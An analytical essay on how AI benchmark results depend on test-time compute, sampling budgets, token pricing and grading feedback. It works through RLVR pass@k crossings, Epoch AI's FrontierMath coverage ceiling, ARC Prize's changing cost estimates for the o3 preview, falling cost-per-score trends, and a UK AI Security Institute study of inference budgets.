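Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. The model may train for a long time without solving such a problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make its answers less varied, and the rare solution can disappear before training rewards it. Zhou tested a fix that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on any problem the base model fails eight times in a row. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 was 73.0% with the fix, 68.3% with ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the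 base model.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper's data call for caution. It reports that GRPO lost 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems in total, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing. Its scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' published pass@1 and pass@256 figures to the decimal on both benchmarks, so they may not be an independent replication.

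### What a crossing shows

A crossing shows that the base model solved more problems in total at that number of attempts, but the trained model may still have learned to solve new ones. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems out of 100 and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. The trained model leads by 63% to 4% with one attempt, the curves cross at about 41 attempts, and the base model eventually leads by 80% to 70%. But the trained model's 70 problems could include all 20 that the base model could never solve.

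A list of the problems each model solved is therefore better evidence than the two curves. Yue and colleagues' lists support their conclusion for the cases they checked and the number of attempts they made.

There is also no sharp line between improving an old ability and adding a new one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%. The chance of solving the problem rises from about one in 1,000 to 60%. A researcher who samples the base model a few thousand times will probably find a correct solution and conclude that training only made the model more reliable. If the problem takes 20 steps, the same training raises the chance from about one in a million to 36%. A few thousand samples from the base model will probably include no correct solution, so the improvement looks like a new ability.

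The crossing point also depends on the testing method. Cheng and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness improved a trained model's coverage at large k. But when Yue and colleagues increased a trained model's randomness to match its base model's, the base model still led, so differences in randomness don't explain every crossing. Equal k doesn't always mean equal compute, because response lengths can differ. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, training on one field at a time made responses longer in mathematics and science but shorter in programming and logic, so a crossing could move if the plot used tokens instead of k on its horizontal axis.

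Yue and colleagues describe their result more cautiously than its critics sometimes suggest. On their project page, they say they are not claiming that RLVR can never go beyond the base model, and they allow that larger models and more data could change the outcome. In a later conference talk, they reported a preliminary test in which the pattern also held for Magistral-medium, a much stronger RLVR model. They limited their main conclusion to the RLVR methods then used in the open-source community.

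In practice, a crossing at k = 100 matters only to someone who has an exact checker and can afford hundreds of attempts.

### Epoch AI's ceiling for FrontierMath

In October 2025, the best single-run score on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three difficulty tiers was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimates how many of these problems at least one existing model could solve, given enough attempts. Lucky guesses are a minor concern because the answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions.

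Epoch AI ran GPT-5 through the benchmark 32 times and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer points to coverage than the one before, so the curve flattened even on a logarithmic axis.

| Runs | GPT-5 coverage | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent coverage | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
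| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points | 40% | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points | 45% | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points | 49% | 4.0 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points | Not run | |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the last. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would gain another half point and stop below 50%, and ChatGPT Agent would gain about six points. Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 79 others from various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. ChatGPT Agent was the only model to solve 14 of those, probably because it could search the web.

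Epoch AI estimated the ceiling by starting from 57% and adding 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming they would solve entirely different problems. It added another 6 points for all the other models, by analogy with ChatGPT Agent, and rounded the total to 70%. Allowing for up to 10% of the problems being faulty, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time.

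The estimate depends heavily on how the gains shrink. Epoch AI assumed that each doubling adds about one point less than the last. The figures fit almost as well if each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, about 73% for GPT-5 and 83% for ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5 would then level off at about 50%, close to Epoch AI's figure, but ChatGPT Agent would eventually gain about 20 more points instead of six. Adding up the pieces as Epoch AI did would then give a total above 100%, so the method would not produce a ceiling. Epoch AI calls this part of its estimate guesswork and notes that very slow, unlimited growth would also fit the GPT-5 data.

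Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them, which makes it unlikely that many unsolved problems were just slightly too hard. But if GPT-5 had a one in 1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, as in the ten-step example above, it would fail all 132 attempts about 88% of the time.

Epoch AI had projected that single-run scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A model that scores 70% has solved 203 problems, so even if these include all 165 (57%) that the earlier runs solved between them, at least 38 are new. At 90%, at least 96 are new. Either score would show that the newer model can solve problems that all 127 earlier runs missed, which is stronger evidence of new ability than a higher score on the original 165. It wouldn't prove the 2025 ceiling wrong, because that ceiling applied only to the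 models of that time.

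## Putting dollars on the plot

A horizontal axis in dollars shows how much each score costs to reach. It lets a reader compare a model with a person, or with another model whose tokens are priced differently. But converting to dollars requires a price, and a different price can move a point tenfold along the axis even though the model did the same work.

### From tokens to dollars

The basic formula is:

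cost per question = total tokens × price per token ÷ number of questions

Providers quote prices per million tokens and usually charge more for output than for input, so the two costs should be calculated separately and added together. The total should include hidden reasoning, discarded attempts and any model calls used to score the answers.

Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 500-token question costs a tenth of a cent, and a 20,000-token response costs 20 cents. A majority vote over 64 such attempts costs about $12.90 per question, or $386 for a 30-question benchmark.

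Some price comparisons blend a model's input and output prices into one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an index of AI prices, uses three parts input to one part output. For the model above, the blended price is $4 per million tokens, which would put a single attempt at about 8 cents, less than half its true cost. This blend suits a system that reads long documents and writes short replies, but it is a poor fit for a reasoning model working on a short maths problem.

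### Price, provider's cost and user's cost

The formula normally gives a list price, which can differ from what a buyer pays. Providers give discounts for input they have already processed, for jobs that can wait, and for large contracts. Zhu notes that the size of the contract discounts isn't public. A model may also have more than one list price. At release, one model in Zhu's sample had a discounted launch price from its developer, a standard price recorded by an aggregator, and resellers' prices.

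The provider's own cost depends on chips, electricity and how fully its servers are used. A company may charge far more than its cost or sell at a loss, and outsiders can seldom work out what the cost is. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody can turn that total into a cost per token without knowing how much of it went to training and how many tokens the models processed.

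Tokens are only part of the user's cost. Someone also has to set up the software, deal with failed runs and check the answers. Checking is almost free on a benchmark with an answer key, so a dollar axis leaves it out.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the token counts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

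| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger run used 170 times as many tokens and scored 11.8 points more, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Dividing tokens by samples gives roughly 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so all the extra compute went to more samples. The slope therefore doesn't show what longer reasoning would have achieved.

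The names of the two runs are easy to confuse. ARC Prize calls the smaller run "high-efficiency", while much of the press coverage calls the larger one "o3 high" because it used more compute.

At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize now uses, the smaller run cost $2,680, or about $35 for each puzzle solved. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved the equivalent of 12 more puzzles, so each additional solution cost about $38,000. The published average of $4,560 per task is much lower because it spreads the cost over all 100 tasks, including the many that the model would have solved with six samples.

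### Three prices for the same tokens

The model wasn't on sale, so ARC Prize had to use a substitute price, and it has used three. In December 2024 it reported a cost of $6,677 for a six-sample run on 400 public puzzles. Its table lists 111 million tokens for that run, which works out to about $60 per million. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI product, at about $600 per million. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million.

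| Price per million tokens | Smaller run, per task | Larger run, per task | Larger run against a $5 human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 | 684 times |
| $600 (March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 | 6,840 times |
| $80 (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 | 912 times |

Contemporary reports agree with these figures. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives about $200 a task for the smaller run under o1-pro pricing. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. Only the price had changed, although the headline could suggest that the run had used more computation than first thought.

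Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defended the o1-pro price as a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute involved. But if o1-pro's high price per token covers extra attempts that don't appear in the customer's token count, then applying it to a count that already includes all 1,024 attempts charges for the same kind of work twice. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1-pro to settle this, and the same doubt applies to o3-pro.

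Applying the same new token price to every run leaves the slope at about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost. The slope changes only if a chart mixes prices, as ARC Prize's updated table appears to do. The table still lists the six-sample run on the public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 a task. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out to about $600 per million, the old o1-pro price. At $80 per million, it would cost $8,880, or $22 a task.

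The leftover $80 price would distort a chart of the public puzzles. The table uses it to put the larger public run at $760,000, so that run appears to cost 11 times as much as the smaller one, even though it used 86 times as many tokens. The score rises 8.7 points between the two runs, so the slope is 8.2 points per tenfold increase in dollars but only 4.5 per tenfold increase in tokens.

The same pair of runs shows how estimating cost from a compute ratio can go wrong. ARC Prize had said the larger configuration used roughly 172 times the compute. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the larger public run, which he called a ballpark estimate. At the same price per token, the 9.5 billion tokens in ARC Prize's table come to about $570,000, about half his estimate.

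### ARC Prize's cost rule

The o3 results led ARC Prize to require a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every reported score. It called cost a solid starting point and reported both the total cost and the cost per task.

It also had a $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. The smaller o3 run qualified and took first place. Its total is $2,010 at $60 per million tokens and $2,680 at $80, both within the limit. At the o1-pro price it is $20,100, about twice the limit. So a run's eligibility can depend on a price that no customer has paid for that model.

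ARC Prize reports paying people roughly $5 per task. At the $80 price, the smaller run cost about five times as much as a person, and the larger one about 900 times as much. Showing the cost beside the scores is useful because 87.5% sounds like human-level performance, but the larger run spent $4,560 on each small puzzle to reach it.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for a newer benchmark of interactive tasks, still plots score against cost per task and connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels. But cost alone doesn't identify the system tested, which includes the scaffold (the software around the model). In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard scaffold. With a scaffold that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and at a lower effort setting, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. A reader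 who saw only those costs and scores might conclude that spending more made the model worse.

### The o3 that went on sale

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the same private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize gave that setting no leaderboard score.

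OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview that ARC Prize had tested in December, and that customers couldn't use as much test-time compute as the preview had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model was also smaller. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said that it hadn't trained the released model directly on them.

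These changes came together, so we can't attribute the fall from 75.7% to 53% to the smaller budget alone. But a customer who used the December chart to predict how o3 would perform for them would have overestimated its score by more than 20 percentage points, even going by the smaller run. Nobody could buy the preview, so none of its three dollar figures was a price available to customers.

### Ord's five-year forecast

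In January 2025, Ord used the o3 result to argue that people were misjudging the pace of progress. His essay for Forethought put the larger run at about $3,000 a task and an untrained person at $3, a thousandfold gap. He took Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year and that compute itself gets about 1.4 times cheaper. Together they lower costs about fourfold a year. The time needed to close a gap is then:

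years = log(cost gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, a 1,000-fold cost gap closes in 4.8 years. Ord concluded that o3 offered a glimpse of what the same money would buy around 2030, and that its score didn't represent three months of progress since o1. His best guess was less than six years, but he said he was unsure, among other things, whether efficiency trends from training would carry over to test-time compute.

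The forecast depended only moderately on the borrowed price. If Ord had used the o1-pro price that ARC Prize adopted two months later, the gap would have been ten times larger, and the method would have added another 1.6 years to the forecast.

By the end of 2025, costs had fallen much further than the forecast implied.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
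| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | About 75% | $0.67 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, highest effort | 90.5% | $11.64 |

The GPT-5.2 Pro result comes from an ARC Prize announcement. Willison quotes the announcement, which describes the result as a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year. That factor is based on the $80 price for the o3 preview. With the original $60 price, which is closest to Ord's figure, the cost fell 294-fold, and with the o1-pro price it fell over 2,900-fold. At Ord's fourfold rate, the cost would have fallen only to about $800 by then.

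The GPT-5.1 figure comes from *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025), which compared it with a cost of $200 for the o3 preview and reported a 300-fold fall. The $200 was the o1-pro estimate, which ARC Prize replaced two weeks later. At $80 per million tokens, the starting cost is $27 and the fall is 40-fold. This smaller fall is still ten times what Ord's rate implied for a year. It brought the cost of a 75% score to less than a seventh of the $5 that ARC Prize gives for a human.

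### Why the cost of a score can collapse

Ord's method treats progress as a steady fall in the compute needed for the same result. Where a curve is nearly flat, a modest improvement in the model can cut the cost of a fixed score far more. If a new model scores higher by the same amount at every budget, then:

cost reduction = 10^(gain in points ÷ points per tenfold)

The o3 preview gained about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost. A model that scored 5.3 points higher with six samples, and followed a parallel line, would reach any given score at a tenth of the cost. A model that scored 11.8 points higher with six samples would match the o3 preview's larger run at 1/170 of the cost. The most expensive results on a flat curve are therefore the most likely to become cheap quickly, because the next model may match them without the extra samples.

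This explanation fits the o3 case best, because two points can't show that the line was straight, and later models may not follow a parallel one. Some of the gain may also be specific to these puzzles. Because the benchmark was public, ARC Prize thought even the released o3 had probably been indirectly exposed to it. The fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1 may therefore overstate the fall on unfamiliar tasks.

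Costs have also dropped quickly on other benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year on average, with falls of 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

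The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, and the compute needed falls more slowly than the price.

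At the average rate, Ord's thousandfold gap would close in 2.7 years instead of 4.8. For o3, most of the gap closed in the first year, which was faster still. GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 was about four times Ord's $3. Closing the rest of the gap would take about six months at 13-fold a year, or about ten and a half months at 4.7-fold. At either rate, the cost of the larger run's score would fall to a human's within two years of the o3 demonstration.

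The outcome supports ARC Prize's December 2024 prediction that these capabilities would compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Ord's best guess of under six years held as an upper limit, but he treated the result as an early look at 2030 capabilities, which was much too slow. He was right about what customers could get at the time, though, since the o3 on sale four months after the demonstration scored 53%.

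### What the falling-cost figures leave out

Other estimates of the fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which cost-of-pass, roughly the expected cost of getting one correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME. Zhu reviews estimates that run from fivefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the method and the level of performance. A rate from one benchmark is therefore a weak basis for forecasting costs on another.

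Zhu's index fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all over the last seven months. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, taking into account how many tokens each model uses. Zhu tracks list prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for capability, so a model doesn't count as cheaper for reaching the same answer in a tenth of the tokens. Zhu also tried to build an index per completed task, but it covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

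In Zhu's data, the list price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year, and nearly all the savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. So the cost curve for an old model barely shifts left over time. To get the savings, a company has to switch models and check that the new one still does the job.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, also objected that AI companies make losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. Subsidies could make the price level misleading, but they don't explain the trend well. If a company always charges half its cost, its prices fall at the same yearly rate as if it charged the full cost. For subsidies alone to produce a 13-fold fall two years in a row, the share of the provider's cost covered by the price would have to shrink to 1/169 of its original value.

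The other reader, writing as Mira, argued that finished work also requires retries, verification and a person to approve the result, so the total cost would fall much more slowly. The arithmetic supports this. If a task uses $10 of tokens and $20 of a person's time, a 13-fold fall in the token price lowers the total from $30 to about $20.80, and any further falls would save less than a dollar more.

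### Cost against value

Whether $4,560 is too much to pay for an answer depends on the question. It is far too much for a puzzle that someone will solve for $5, but answers to some questions are worth much more than $4,560.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme being considered as a US quantum-resistant standard. HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field, found the attack, which effectively halves the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at API prices.

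The same $100,000 would have paid for about 22 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the larger o3 run's rate. Nobody has put a dollar value on the HAWK result, and the attack didn't protect any existing system because HAWK wasn't in use. But a flaw found at this stage costs far less to deal with than one found after companies have built the scheme into their products. $100,000 is a modest price for finding it this early, especially as the earlier reviews had missed it.

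A buyer can't know in advance that a search will succeed, so the relevant comparison is:

chance of success × value of a success > cost of the tokens + cost of checking

If each search cost $100,000 and only one in ten found anything, each success would cost $1 million on average, and the $100,000 for HAWK would cover only the search that succeeded. Anthropic hasn't published a success rate for such searches, but it did report a second result at about the same cost, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

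The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. It runs from start to finish, so researchers could confirm it by breaking a key. The AES attack is far too demanding to run, and Anthropic reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the method, which the model had found in a week.

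## Comparing two models on the same plot

Developers usually publish a scaling plot to show that a new model is better than an older one or a rival. One curve can beat another by lying further to the left, by rising more steeply or by levelling off at a higher score. Testing both models at a single budget doesn't show which of these improvements the better model has made.

### Left shift, slope and plateau

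Suppose an old model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens per question, gains 20 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, and levels off at 60%. The table compares it with three possible successors.

| Tokens per question | Old model | Shifted left | Steeper | Higher plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
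| 1 million | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The model whose curve is shifted left reaches each score with about a third of the old model's tokens. The steeper model gains 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Both level off at 60%. The model with the higher plateau matches the old one up to 60% and then keeps climbing. A test at 1,000 tokens would show only the left shift, a test at 100,000 would show no difference among the four models, and a test at a million would show only the higher plateau.

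A left shift means that the new model reaches the same score with less compute; the old model could have matched it with about three times as much. A steeper slope is most useful to people with large compute budgets, because the new model's lead grows with compute until the curves level off. A higher plateau means that the new model answers questions the old one would have missed with any amount of compute.

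In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the left shift is the least impressive improvement, because when the compute required rises exponentially, cutting it by a constant factor isn't usually considered great progress. He would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs. A program that looks d moves ahead, with b options at each move, has to examine about b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the decision, which at best cuts the number to about b^(d/2). The number of positions still grows exponentially with d, but the same compute now lets the program look twice as far ahead, so the slope doubles when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

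His ranking makes sense for judging a method, but a large left shift may matter more to a buyer than a better slope. The cost of matching the o3 preview's best ARC-AGI-1 score fell sharply within a year, so more buyers could afford that result, regardless of whether the slope changed.

A left shift can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose a model's full curve is S-shaped, with scores of 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% at successive tenfold increases in compute. A new model has the same curve shifted left by a factor of ten. If a developer tests both at only the two lowest budgets, the old model rises from 5% to 20% and the new one from 20% to 50%. The measured slope doubles because the new model is on a steeper part of the same curve, so slopes are comparable only over the same range of scores.

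Converting tokens to dollars at a fixed price moves a curve sideways without changing its slope, so it can cancel a left shift. If a new model needs a third as many tokens but each token costs three times as much, the shift disappears on a dollar axis.

Ord's example of a better slope is a chart from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The chart shows how well several models and human experts did on machine learning research tasks, given different amounts of time. Ord says the human curve breaks away from the others because it is steeper. Experts and models don't cost the same per hour, but if each has a fixed hourly price, the human curve would still be steeper on a dollar axis. The models on the chart date from 2024, so it doesn't show whether humans still have this advantage.

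### o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Two curves have to overlap on the compute axis before a reader can compare them at the same budget. OpenAI's o1 and o3 didn't overlap on the ARC-AGI-1 chart that accompanied the o3 preview in December 2024. The released o1 scored between 25% and 32%, while the o3 preview scored 76% in its smaller run and 88% in its larger one. According to Forethought, the smaller run used more than 10 times as much compute as o1 at its low setting, and the larger run used more than 1,000 times as much. Many people took the higher scores as a huge advance in three months, despite this difference in compute.

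Nobody outside OpenAI could see what o1 would have scored with o3's compute budget. If o1 would have climbed to 70%, most of the improvement came from using more compute. If it would have levelled off at 35%, o3 was a major advance. The published points are compatible with both. Ord suspects that OpenAI had an internal version of the chart in which the two models' compute ranges overlapped.

He drew a separate line through each group of points. The line for the released o1 was above the one for its earlier versions, which meant it could reach any given score at about a third of the cost. It may also have been slightly steeper, but the data were noisy, and an S-shaped curve gets steeper as it approaches 50% anyway. He thought o3 probably improved on o1 at equal cost too, but he couldn't be sure, because o1's curve might have bent or levelled off before reaching o3's budgets.

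A single line is unlikely to fit both models. o1 gained only 7 points between its lowest and highest scores, and the line would then have to rise another 44 points to reach o3's smaller run. Something besides compute probably changed, but it may not have been general reasoning ability. The chart labelled the o3 results "tuned" because o3 had trained on the benchmark's public puzzles. When ARC Prize published the results, it hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

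ARC Prize argued that the scores didn't come from brute force, because GPT-4 could not have reached them with any amount of extra compute. That may be true, but it doesn't show how o3 compares with o1, which was already a reasoning model. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list of scores from Mike Knoop of ARC Prize, which puts o1 Pro at about 50%. This suggests the o1 family could score above 32%.

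The released o3 is a somewhat better comparison because, according to OpenAI, it wasn't trained directly on the puzzles. It scored 53% at medium effort, 21 points above o1's best setting on the December chart, though the budgets still weren't matched. The score is conservative because ARC Prize counted seven unanswered tasks as wrong. The gap supports Ord's guess that o3 was a real improvement, though a much smaller one than the jump from 32% to 88%.

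### o3's two scores on FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced a FrontierMath score for o3 on 20 December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives it as 25.2%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said when asked about the result that he expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

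On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the newly released o3 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). To anyone who remembered only the headline number, o3 seemed to have lost more than half its ability.

OpenAI had given some warning. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December chart also showed two scores for o3, one of about 10% or less and one of about 25%, and Epoch AI's result was close to the lower one. But outsiders didn't know what separated the two scores, and most of the discussion was about the higher one.

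Several things differed between the 25% and the 10%.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3 |
| Compute | "Aggressive", amount undisclosed | At most 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, undisclosed | Epoch AI's, with a Python tool |
| Questions | Probably an early set of 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

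Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the scaffold, the compute and the question set as possible reasons for such gaps, without choosing among them. The question set can't be the whole explanation if the 180 problems were all part of the later 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, which would be almost 16% of the larger set even if o3 had failed every other problem.

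The token limit may not explain much by itself either. When Epoch AI later gave GPT-5 ten times the usual limit, its score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so at least one of those four points must have come from variation between runs. If o3 hit the limit as rarely, removing the limit would have closed little of the 15-point gap. But OpenAI could have used more compute in other ways, such as making o3 reason for longer on every problem or choosing among many attempts.

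The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool, and Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that, according to Glazer, OpenAI's results came from far longer reasoning than users could get, and the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Compute is therefore a likely cause of much of the o3-mini gap, and perhaps of o3's. But the o3 model had also changed, so its 15-point gap can't be attributed to compute alone.

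OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems, owns them and has access to all but a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This is a reason to give more weight to an outside test, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

Neither figure belongs on a chart with current FrontierMath scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model could now score higher or lower than o3 did partly because the benchmark has changed.

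The scores a launch post gives for rival models can change after it is published. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's post announcing GPT-6 Astra. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. A reader who looked at the wrong moment would have misjudged Astra's lead by several points, although none of the models had changed.

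### The UK AI Security Institute's study

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) avoids many of these problems by comparing models run with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. The researchers ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, but no model was tested on all seven under the same conditions.

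The limit on input and output tokens combined ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run, depending on the benchmark. Each task had five runs under each condition. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software stopped it if it kept submitting the same one.

The researchers ran every task on the five main benchmarks with and without oracle feedback. With oracle feedback, the software marked each submission as correct or incorrect, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without it, the software confirmed only that it had saved the model's answer. The two cybersecurity tests (a set of 71 hacking challenges and a simulated attack on a company network) used only oracle feedback.

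The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that other evaluators typically use and the study's own limit. The plus-or-minus figures show the spread across models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
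| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. In TerminalBench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands. SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations. The spreads in the first two rows are almost as large as the gains, so some models benefited far more than others. The FrontierMath result is also fragile because the study used only the 12 public problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

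TerminalBench's small gain is weak evidence that more compute wouldn't help, because its budget rose by only about a third. McFadyen and colleagues describe both TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which had a similarly small gain, as having little headroom. But TerminalBench's slope per tenfold increase in budget was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, because its budget rose more than 600-fold and the average score barely moved.

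### The effect of feedback

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission. Further submissions raised this to about 50% with oracle feedback, a gain of 25.2 points, and to about 33% without it, a gain of 9.3 points.

Lenient grading can't explain this. A small language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts against two stronger models. Where the two stronger models agreed, the small model had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers and had rejected 22 of 184 right ones.

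The gain came from telling the model to keep looking when its answer was wrong, which a user without the answer key can't do. The lower figure is also inflated, because the study counted any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was smaller, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback on eventual success wasn't statistically significant.

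If one developer tested its model on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and another tested an equally good model without it, the first model would appear to lead by about 17 points at the same token budget. A fair comparison therefore needs the same submission rules and the same token budgets.

A fair comparison also needs both models to divide the token budget the same way. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting. The three most recent models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, so a test that used only short runs would have made them look closer to their predecessors.

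### How newer models improved

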